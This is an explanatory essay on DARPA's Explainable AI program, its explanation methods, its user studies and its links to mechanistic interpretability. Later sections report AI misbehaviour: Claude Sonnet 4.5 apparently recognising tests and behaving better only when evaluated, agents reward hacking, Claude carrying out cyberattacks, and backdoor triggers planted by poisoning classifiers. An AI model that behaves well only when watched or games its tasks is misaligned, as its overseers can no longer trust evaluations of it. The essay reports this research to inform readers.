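# The legacy of David Gunning's DARPA Explainable AI program

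## What Gunning's program set out to do, and how it shaped the explainability field

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Explainable AI (XAI) program from 2017 to 2021. It paid universities and companies to build machine-learning systems that explain their outputs to users, and to test with users whether the explanations help. David Gunning created the program and managed its first half. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a slide deck he presented to prospective bidders that August, lists six questions a user might ask an AI system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The other four are about why the system didn't choose another option, when it succeeds, when it fails, and how to correct its errors.

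Intelligence analysts were already using machine learning to keep up with more video and imagery than they could watch, but the software flagged items without giving a reason. In an early 2019 interview with TechTalks, *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence*, Gunning recalled an analyst who had to put her name on every recommendation she passed on and would take the blame if it was wrong. The software showed her nothing that would help her tell a sound recommendation from a false alarm.

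### Black boxes, explanations and faithfulness

Researchers call a model like the analyst's a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after training, often with a separate, simpler method. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a well-known method of this kind. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the black box responds, and fits a simple model that imitates the black box for inputs close to the original. The weights of the simple model are the explanation.

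Ribeiro and his coauthors tested LIME on a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. They taught it to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but that number fell to three after LIME showed them which parts of the image led to each prediction.

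A picture that marks the parts of an input that a method scores as most important to the output is a saliency map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a way to draw one using the network's internal values. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works out how much the score for a class, say "tiger cat", would rise if the values in a grid rose, and averages this over the grid to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted grids. With $A^k$ for grid $k$, $y^c$ for the score of class $c$ and $Z$ for the number of cells in a grid:

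$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that support the class. For common networks of the time, $L^c$ was a 14-by-14 heat map.

A saliency map can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the computation the model performed. Ribeiro and colleagues measured it on decision trees and regressions that were simple enough to read directly and used at most ten features for any prediction. Their method, LIME, recovered more than 90% of those features. They could run this check only because they already knew which features each model used, and nobody knows that for a deep network.

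### David Gunning

Gunning trained in cognitive psychology and moved into computer science through the US Air Force. XAI was his third tour as a DARPA program manager, according to DARPA's *The AI intermediary* (2018), a podcast episode about his career. In the 1990s he managed Command Post of the Future, which combined data from different feeds in a single display. The US Army later used it for command and control in Iraq and Afghanistan. From 2003 to 2008 he managed the Personalized Assistant that Learns program, whose contractor SRI International turned a small part of the research into Siri. Both programs produced software for people other than its developers. He kept that emphasis in XAI, which he aimed at "the lay user" rather than machine-learning engineers, who he thought were already getting good tools. In 2019 he handed the program to Matt Turek, a computer-vision researcher who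 had joined DARPA the year before.

Gunning discussed the risks of AI, mostly those involving weapons, in two interviews around the start of 2019. In Silicon Republic's *I've worked enough with the US military* (2019), he said he did not want an arms race over "the most vicious AI system around", but was not sure how to avoid one and did not want the United States to fall behind. He understood the Google employees who had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to detect objects in images and video, but disagreed with them. He told TechTalks that Defense Department policy would always keep lethal autonomous systems under human supervision, and that DARPA did not engage with that policy question. He said only that AI safety had many open research questions and that DARPA was interested in it. He pointed to Assured Autonomy, a separate DARPA project on keeping a system's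 behavior within set bounds.

Gunning argued that explainability would help soldiers know when to trust a system and when to leave it alone. He did not present it in either interview as a guard against AI systems escaping human control. In 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, Gunning, Turek and two colleagues published a retrospective on the program in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. They wrote that the AI apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity".

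### How DARPA set up the program

DARPA spent a year surveying researchers before it called for proposals in August 2016. It wanted techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. By that standard, explanations fail if they make users trust a bad system more.

Work on the program began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven technical teams, each of which had to supply both an explainable model and an interface for presenting its explanations. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. Five of the technical teams worked on data analytics, three on autonomy, and three on both. In the autonomy work, an operator must decide which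 missions to hand to a drone or a vehicle. Gunning had told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million per technical team per year. If DARPA kept to that range, the eleven teams cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

DARPA divided the technical work into three strategies. Gunning's November 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, shows how the teams adopted them.

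- **Interpretable models** have a structure that a person can read directly. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas chose probabilistic logic models, which are not neural networks, to recognize activities in videos of cooking and laboratory work. Users were to explore the model, correct it and add their own background knowledge.
- **Deep explanation** keeps the neural network and modifies or extends it so that it yields reasons as well as answers. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley trained one network to decide and another to put the explanation into words. In one of Gunning's examples the label "downy woodpecker" comes with a sentence about black and white plumage and a red spot on the crown. Network dissection, which matches single units inside a network to visual concepts, also belongs here.
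- **Model induction** leaves the trained model alone and experiments on it. Charles River Analytics, by Gunning's account, planned to feed a system millions of simulated inputs, observe the outputs and infer a causal model that accounts for them. RISE, a method from the Boston University members of the Berkeley team, hides random parts of an image, records how the output changes, and builds a saliency map from the results.

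DARPA originally planned to end the program by running the systems on common test problems. It dropped this plan once work was under way, judging that it would learn more from a wide range of problems. That may well have been right for exploratory research, but it left the program without a direct comparison of its three strategies.

### Accuracy against explainability

All three strategies assumed that more accurate models tend to be less explainable. Gunning's briefing illustrates this with a chart that plots accuracy against explainability, showing deep learning as accurate but opaque and decision trees as readable but less accurate. The chart is labeled "notional", meaning that its points are illustrations and not measurements. DARPA hoped to fill the chart's empty corner with models that were both accurate and explainable.

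The program assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, as was common at the time. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that such a trade-off typically exists, and Ribeiro and colleagues thought that models built to be readable lose flexibility, accuracy or efficiency. By 2021 the program's managers had partly changed their minds. In their retrospective, they reported evidence that explainability can improve performance. They suggested that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra supervision, so it may learn a better representation of the world, but they conceded that this may not hold in all cases.

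Turek's July 2021 slide deck, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, supported this view with numbers from a method called Guided Zoom. In *Guided Zoom*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) started from the fact that an image classifier's top few guesses often include the right answer even when its first guess is wrong. On one set of dog photographs, their network's first guess was right 86.9% of the time, while its top five guesses included the right breed 98.9% of the time.

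Guided Zoom uses saliency maps to choose among those guesses. For each candidate class, it finds the spot in the image that most supports the class and cuts out a patch around it. A second network, trained on such patches from images that the first network classified correctly, scores how well the patch fits the class. The method then blacks out the spot and repeats the procedure twice, so that it can pick up a bird's tail after its head, for example. It combines the scores by giving the original prediction a weight of 0.4 and the successive patches weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

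| Image set | Network alone | Guided Zoom, as reported by Turek | Guided Zoom, top three guesses, in Bargal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 120 dog breeds | 86.9% | 88.3% | 88.4% |
| 100 aircraft variants | 87.5% | 88.9% | 89.1% |

Guided Zoom improves accuracy, but by less when the starting network is stronger. With the stronger network, accuracy rises from 86.5% to 87.7% on birds and from 89.9% to 90.7% on aircraft. These gains are weak support for a general claim about explainability. All three image sets involve telling apart classes that look almost alike, a task where a close look at a small detail is bound to help. Guided Zoom also adds a second network, and Bargal and colleagues report no run in which that network received patches chosen without a saliency map. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra network and the closer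 view.

This evidence also does not test the trade-off in Gunning's chart, which concerned whether a kind of model that people can follow must be less accurate than one they cannot. Guided Zoom leaves the original network as opaque as before and improves accuracy without anyone needing to see the saliency maps. It shows that a tool invented for explanation can also correct errors. The managers proposed that a system could learn better by training to explain itself, but this does not happen in Guided Zoom because the original network is never retrained.

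### The program's effect on the field

The managers wrote in their retrospective that the program "certainly acted as a catalyst" for explainability research, inside and outside DARPA. They gave no count of papers before and after 2017, no citation figures and no list of later programs modeled on theirs. A rise in the number of papers would not show that the program caused it, because the use of deep learning was also rising. Gunning and Aha made this connection in 2019, writing that explainability research had grown along with the use of opaque models. They also noted many recent workshops on the subject at the main AI conferences, but did not credit DARPA for them.

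Press attention came quickly. Gunning's November 2017 update reproduces fourteen headlines from the preceding eight months, most of them about opening up or explaining AI, and five of them name DARPA. One of the others, from the month the program started, reports that Oracle was already working on "explainable AI". Turek's slides record some outside uptake. GE Healthcare worked with the Rutgers team to explain a model that detects collapsed lungs, and the Carnegie Mellon team applied its tools to TrojAI, a program on sabotaged models run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. These were collaborations, and neither is evidence that another funder copied the program's design.

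The explainability field also had sources outside DARPA's program. Long before deep learning, researchers were working on explanations for expert systems, which were built on rules. Those systems could print the chain of rules behind an answer, though Gunning and Aha thought such traces fell short of what users needed. LIME also predates the program. The managers' retrospective lists it among the ideas of 2015, and the paper was posted in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call. In April 2016 the European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reads the law as creating a "right to explanation" for automated decisions, and argues that it made explainability a matter of compliance for companies.

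The same paper is the most pointed recent critique of the program's influence. Afroogh and colleagues, who come from more than thirty universities and companies, accept that DARPA turned explainable AI into a formal research field but regret the direction it took. They say the program made post-hoc methods mainstream by funding techniques like LIME and Grad-CAM, while models that are interpretable from the start were largely neglected.

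The XAI program did not fund LIME. It took up Grad-CAM after the method already existed and paid for some of its later development. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues thank the Office of Naval Research and TerraSwarm, a research center in a different program that had DARPA among its sponsors. Selvaraju and colleagues first posted Grad-CAM in October 2016, seven months before the XAI teams started work, and their 2017 conference paper does not acknowledge DARPA. The final version, published in a journal in 2019, acknowledges a DARPA XAI grant to two of its authors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra. Both had joined the XAI team led by the defense contractor Raytheon BBN, which listed Grad-CAM among its techniques.

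Interpretable models were one of the three strategies in the program's first briefing, so calling them an "afterthought" is unfair to the plan. The Dallas team worked on nothing else, and the team at the University of California, Los Angeles combined neural networks with readable graphs and logic. Some deep explanation work was also interpretable by design, such as the Berkeley group's networks, which were built from modules that each learn to recognize one concept. The charge is harder to dismiss as a description of where the effort went. In his 2017 update, Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation, and by early 2019 he was telling TechTalks that deep learning was "sort of the only game in town".

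Afroogh and colleagues also make an argument that would apply to any program of this kind. If a simple explanation completely matched a model's computation, the model would not have been a black box, so an explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful or, at best, of unknown faithfulness. This holds for complete explanations, but the students in the husky experiment only needed to learn that the classifier relied on snow. A partial explanation can be right about what it covers, although users usually cannot tell whether it is.

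Part of the dispute is over what "explainable" means. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose the word over "interpretable" or "transparent" to signal an interest in human psychology, and they used it for both readable models and post-hoc methods. Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as post-hoc explanation of black boxes, which excludes the Dallas team's work. Yet they take their test of success, whether explanations give end users well-founded trust, directly from DARPA. Critics still judge the field by Gunning's goal a decade after his briefing, which is better evidence of the program's influence than anything in the managers' own retrospective.

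## Network dissection and the comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Gunning wanted explanations for the people who use AI systems, but his program also funded research on the networks themselves. David Bau, Antonio Torralba and colleagues at MIT developed network dissection, which searches an image network for single units that respond to things people have words for, such as trees or airplanes. A unit is one artificial neuron or, in an image network, one channel, which is a learned filter that the network applies at every position in the picture. Each of the coarse grids that Grad-CAM adds up is the output of one unit.

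Network dissection is the part of the program's work closest to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what internal parts and algorithms a trained network uses to produce its outputs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have teams working on mechanistic interpretability, largely out of concern for AI safety.

### Matching units to concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of about 1,200 concepts appears. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. The researchers ran the images through a network and recorded each unit's output at every position. For each unit, they set a threshold that its output exceeds only 0.5% of the time, enlarged its grid of outputs to the size of the image, and kept the region above the threshold.

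If $M_k(x)$ is that region for unit $k$ in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that people labeled with concept $c$, the score is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, summed over all images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio is called intersection over union, and a perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since two equally large regions reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. It is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 1% of the pixels would score about 0.005.

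Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret in a network's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels.

The same paper tested whether single units are the right thing to look at. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in a layer with random mixtures of them and undid the mixing in the next layer, so the network's output stayed the same. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned concepts with individual units, although the network's accuracy did not depend on this alignment.

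### Switching units off

A unit that responds to snow might play no part in recognizing ski resorts. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching off part of a network and seeing how its behavior changes. Early results were discouraging for researchers hoping to learn from single units. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind reported that units tuned to one class mattered no more to overall accuracy than other units.

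Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy does not show how much removing a unit harms particular classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds, accuracy over 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and 23 for youth hostels. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, again concluded that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalizes. Both findings can be true, because a unit can matter a lot for a few classes without having much effect on average accuracy.

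Bau, Zhu and colleagues give the fullest version of the method in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (PNAS, 2020). They studied VGG-16, a standard image classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a second network to mark 1,825 concepts automatically instead of using hand-labeled images, and they raised the share of positions above each unit's threshold to 1%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors.

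One of these units responds to airplanes, though the network was never given a label for them. Its overlap score is only 9%, yet on a separate set of photographs its output alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. A unit with a modest overlap score can therefore be a useful detector. The automatic labels are also rough, which limits how high any unit can score.

The researchers then forced chosen units to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from everything else.

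| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort accuracy (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. But the researchers chose the 20 units by how much accuracy fell without them, not by what they had matched. So the experiment is strong evidence that the network relies on few units for each class, but weaker evidence that the names people give those units describe what they do.

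Bau and colleagues ran a more direct test on networks that generate pictures, this time choosing units by concept. In a network that draws churches, they switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 images, and the network filled in the walls that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or sky.

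An earlier paper, *GAN Dissection* (2018), by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, used ablation to repair flawed images. A person needed about ten minutes to find 20 units, out of 512, that were producing visible flaws. With those units switched off, human raters preferred the new images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when the researchers switched off 20 random units.

### What DARPA paid for

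The network dissection paper appeared in April 2017, a month before the XAI teams started work. On its project page, Bau and colleagues credit the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship, Toyota, Google and Amazon, among others, but not the XAI program. DARPA therefore did not pay for the original method.

The XAI program helped fund the work that followed the 2017 paper. MIT's library record for the PNAS paper, by Bau and colleagues, lists two science foundation grants and DARPA award FA8750-18-C-0004, which the paper identifies as XAI funding. *GAN Dissection* also acknowledges the program. DARPA was one of several funders in both cases. Its money supported research that intervened on units, which the 2017 paper had only matched to concepts, and that extended the method to image generators.

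The program's teams also used network dissection. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) list an image detector that uses it to identify the most telling features of a new category from a single example. Neuroscientists later adapted the technique in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* to describe what different parts of the human visual system respond to.

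### Where mechanistic interpretability came from

Mechanistic interpretability developed mostly inside AI companies. Chris Olah, who worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, published much of the early research in Distill, an online journal. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that researchers could read the connections between units as "circuits". A car detector, for example, draws on earlier units that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Network dissection labels individual units, while circuits research studies how units combine into an algorithm. Much of the discussion since then has taken place on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, websites popular with people who worry about advanced AI.

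Bau's group knew of this work early. Both *GAN Dissection* and the PNAS paper cite a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues on the role of individual channels. Network dissection predates that article by a year, so it did not come from it.

Single units are harder to use in language models, where one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The forum post *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes this problem, called superposition. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a short list of "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats these features and the channels of an image network as the same kind of unit. Researchers can still follow the old procedure in outline, recording when a feature is active, naming it, then changing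 it and observing the output.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user stated a harmful purpose before asking. The researchers traced the wrong answers to one feature associated with refusal, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. They presented the result as preliminary.

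Bau's later career is better evidence of a connection between the two fields than this likeness, which does not show that one descended from the other. In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and two coauthors published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a language model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and scrambled its internal representation of the subject, so that it no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. In the paper they acknowledged the XAI program and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. The National Science Foundation has since funded a service, led by Bau at Northeastern University, that lets academics experiment on the insides of large models.

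By 2025 the two groups were writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, lists Bau as a coauthor alongside researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organization Apollo Research. The two groups seem to have developed similar ideas independently and later come to share researchers. DARPA had a documented role in this history through its support for Bau, but it did not found the field.

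### One misclassified photograph, explained twice

The PNAS paper describes a classifier error that shows how unit-level explanations differ from saliency maps. Bau and colleagues changed the pixels of a photograph that the classifier had correctly labeled "ski resort". The changes were too small for a person to notice, but the classifier then labeled the photograph "bedroom".

If a Grad-CAM map for "bedroom" highlights part of the slope, an analyst can conclude that activity in that area raised the bedroom score, at least approximately, but she cannot tell what the network detected there. The network might have mistaken the white snow for bed linen, but the map would look the same if something else about the slope were responsible.

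Bau and colleagues instead compared the activity of the most important units before and after the change. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while those for beds, people's heads and sofas became more active in places where the picture showed none of these things. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one.

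That comparison shows only a correlation. To test for a cause, a researcher could switch off the bed and sofa units and run the altered photograph again, but Bau and colleagues do not report doing this. If the label went back to "ski resort", the error depended on those units. If it stayed at "bedroom", other units were enough to produce it. Either result would be more specific than a heat map, but neither would explain why invisible changes to a ski slope activate a bed detector. Explaining that would require tracing the changes through the earlier layers, as circuits researchers try to do.

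### Faithfulness and the case for readable models

A more basic problem is that some saliency maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. A map that describes what a network has learned should change once the learning is gone. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. Plain Grad-CAM passed the test, but passing is only a minimum requirement for faithfulness.

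Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can understand. In one of her examples, a network's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look much alike on the same photograph of a dog. She also denied that understandable models must be less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful variables. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did.

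Rudin's argument is strong where such rules exist, as they do for most of the data that courts and lenders use. It is weaker for photographs and text. Her group has built image classifiers that display similar training examples as the reason for a label, but nobody has built a readable model that performs as well as a large language model. Researchers who study the internals of language models can reply that companies will deploy these systems anyway, so a partial explanation is better than none. That is a good reason to do the research, but the explanations may still misrepresent how the model works.

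Mechanistic explanations can be tested better than most saliency maps, because researchers can change the part they have named and check the result. The test can still mislead. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where Meng and Bau's method locates a fact is a poor guide to which layer to edit to change that fact. The descriptions researchers give to units can also be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that many common ways of scoring these descriptions give almost the same score after large changes to the concept labels, a failure much like the one Adebayo found in saliency maps. A successful intervention is not a complete explanation either. With the refusal feature suppressed, Claude 3.5 Haiku still got about nine of the 129 questions wrong.

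### A field that has lowered its aims

The leading teams have moved away from trying to understand whole models. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's researchers reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at spotting harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind. A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a basic classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could measure progress on. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long tasks carried out by AI agents (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

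Anthropic followed a similar course. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that Claude and other systems have actually misbehaved, including by carrying out cyberattacks on real targets, and investigators want to know what led to it.

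The tools now in use are modest. The Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refine in *Circuits Updates*, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes probes built to detect when an AI agent is gaming its task instead of doing it.

Interpretability has already exposed behavior that ordinary testing missed. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's measured rate of misaligned behavior fell to zero. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the internal signal associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

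### A fallible tool or a deceptive one

The designers of DARPA's program worried that people would misjudge a tool that made mistakes but was not deceptive. They did not build the program to detect models that hide what they are doing, which is a concern of much mechanistic interpretability work.

| | XAI program | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Analysts, operators and other users | Researchers and developers' safety staff |
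| What it explains | A system's outputs, strengths and weaknesses | The computation inside a model |
| Test of success | Whether users understand the system and rely on it appropriately | Whether changing a part has the predicted effect and, increasingly, whether the finding solves a safety problem |
| Feared failure | A user trusts a wrong answer or rejects a right one | A model conceals its aims or behaves well only when watched |

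Network dissection fits the right-hand column better on every row except the last. Its main audience was other researchers and its main test was intervention, but Bau and colleagues were not looking for deception. Gunning and his coauthors saw little urgency in that danger either. In 2021 they called the AI apocalypse "a distant curiosity", describing how the mood had changed since 2015, when superintelligence was in the news. That was a fair description of the systems they had studied, but it has proved to be a poor forecast.

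One piece of the program's work did address hidden behavior. An attacker can poison an image classifier by adding a small mark, or trigger, to some of its training pictures and giving them all the same false label. The classifier works normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the problem. Gunning and colleagues list an interactive debugger for visualizing poisoned training data among the program's results. They say the debugger's developers applied it to data from IARPA's TrojAI program.

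In 2020, Mingjie Sun, Siddhant Agarwal and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University described one way to expose a poisoned classifier. They altered pictures to push a smoothed version of the classifier toward a wrong answer. If the classifier was poisoned, the altered pictures tended to show colors or shapes resembling the trigger. A person could cut these out, paste them onto new images and check whether the classifier gave the attacker's label. The method needed neither the original trigger nor the training data, and it helped people identify poisoned classifiers in a user study.

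This is a direct safety use, and the closest the program came to the problem of a model that behaves well only under test. It is an easier version of that problem because the attacker has planted one fixed response to one visible pattern, so an investigator knows roughly what to look for. Nobody planted Sonnet 4.5's tendency to behave better in tests, and it had no single visible trigger to cut out and paste onto another example.

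## The program's user studies and research on when to trust AI

An accurate explanation doesn't necessarily help people use an AI system better. DARPA wanted users to know when to rely on a system, so the XAI teams tested their explanations on people. By Turek's count, about 12,700 people took part. Researchers guided 1,900 of them in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. The total covers many separate studies, some very small.

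### How the program measured explanations

Eric Vorm's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory graded the design of these studies with an Explanation Scoring System. It covered the task, the explanations and their interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and data collection and analysis. A high score meant that a study was well designed, not that its explanations were good. The program's managers gave no scores in their retrospective, so outsiders cannot use the system to tell the strong studies from the weak ones.

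The psychology team, which included Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein, worked out what to measure in users, and *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) sets out their methods. Users report their satisfaction with an explanation by rating statements about it, such as whether it has enough detail, on a five-point scale. Researchers who did not build the system use a similar checklist, because developers tend to think well of their own explanations. Users also fill in a short questionnaire on why they asked for an explanation.

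A mental model is a user's picture of how an AI system works and when it will fail. The team recommended assessing it in more than one way, for example by having users predict the system's next output, explain its reasoning in their own words or draw a diagram. People who do well on one task may do badly on another. A separate eight-item scale measures trust. Performance covers how well the person and the AI do the job together, including how many cases a user needs to reach a set standard.

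Some teams adopted these measures in the program's later years. The psychologists had tested them only in small studies and asked others to validate them further.

DARPA had also asked the psychology team to build a computational model of explanation and check it against the other teams' results. The managers later called this "a bridge too far". The psychologists instead produced descriptive models, essentially diagrams in which explanations improve the user's mental model, which in turn improves performance and trust. Researchers can use such a diagram to decide what to measure, but not to predict which explanation will work best for a given user. Because DARPA had dropped the common test problems as well, each team reported results from its own task, with its own users.

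### Raising trust and calibrating it

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user either accepts each answer or gives the opposite one. She is correct whenever she accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | User's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
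| No explanation | 72 | 12 | 84 | 80 |
| Persuasive explanation | 78 | 18 | 96 | 80 |
| Discriminating explanation | 76 | 5 | 81 | 91 |

The persuasive explanation leads the user to accept 12 more answers, but six of those are wrong, so her score stays the same. The discriminating explanation raises her score by 11 points, even though she accepts slightly fewer answers than she did without an explanation. Only the discriminating explanation improves trust calibration, which means matching reliance to how reliable the system is in each case. The persuasive explanation increases overreliance, because she accepts more of the system's wrong answers.

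A trust questionnaire could easily favor the persuasive explanation. One item on the psychology team's trust scale includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A user who counted on this AI that much would be wrong in one case out of five, yet agreeing with the item would raise her trust score. The psychologists wrote that mistrust can be justified and that any measure has to detect it, but their scale can do this only if researchers compare the answers with how often the system is right.

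### Strategy games at Oregon State

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, studied 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four quadrants at each turn. The agent chose the attack with the highest expected future score. Its designers had split that score into six types of reward, such as points for damaging an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one:

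$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent expects from action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_c(s,a)$ is the part that comes from reward type $c$. The researchers displayed these parts as bars, which are faithful because they show the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice. A second kind of explanation, a saliency map, showed how much the estimates changed when the researchers altered an object in the game, such as by lowering its health.

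One group saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's next attack, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric.

Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with none. The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent, which predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking enemies. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars.

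No group's predictions were clearly the best. At three of the 14 turns, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with none predicted best. The extra information took time to absorb, and participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of an earlier agent because it had no explicit model of the game. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* describes how they then built an agent that plans ahead in a game based on StarCraft II, and showed users its tree of possible moves and outcomes. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the full tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw only a single level of the tree.

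The researchers then noticed that users also lacked a procedure for studying an explanation. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to learn from exercises. In After-Action Review for AI, a user says what should happen next, watches what happens, explains why it happened, and says what the agent should have done differently.

In the final experiment, everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the procedure. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and more of its reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues do not give the number of participants. Knowing an agent's flaws should help a user decide when not to rely on it, so this is some of the program's best evidence on calibration. But the difference between the groups came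 from the procedure, and no group used the procedure without explanations, so the experiment does not show whether the explanations helped.

### Chest images at Rutgers and advice at Berkeley

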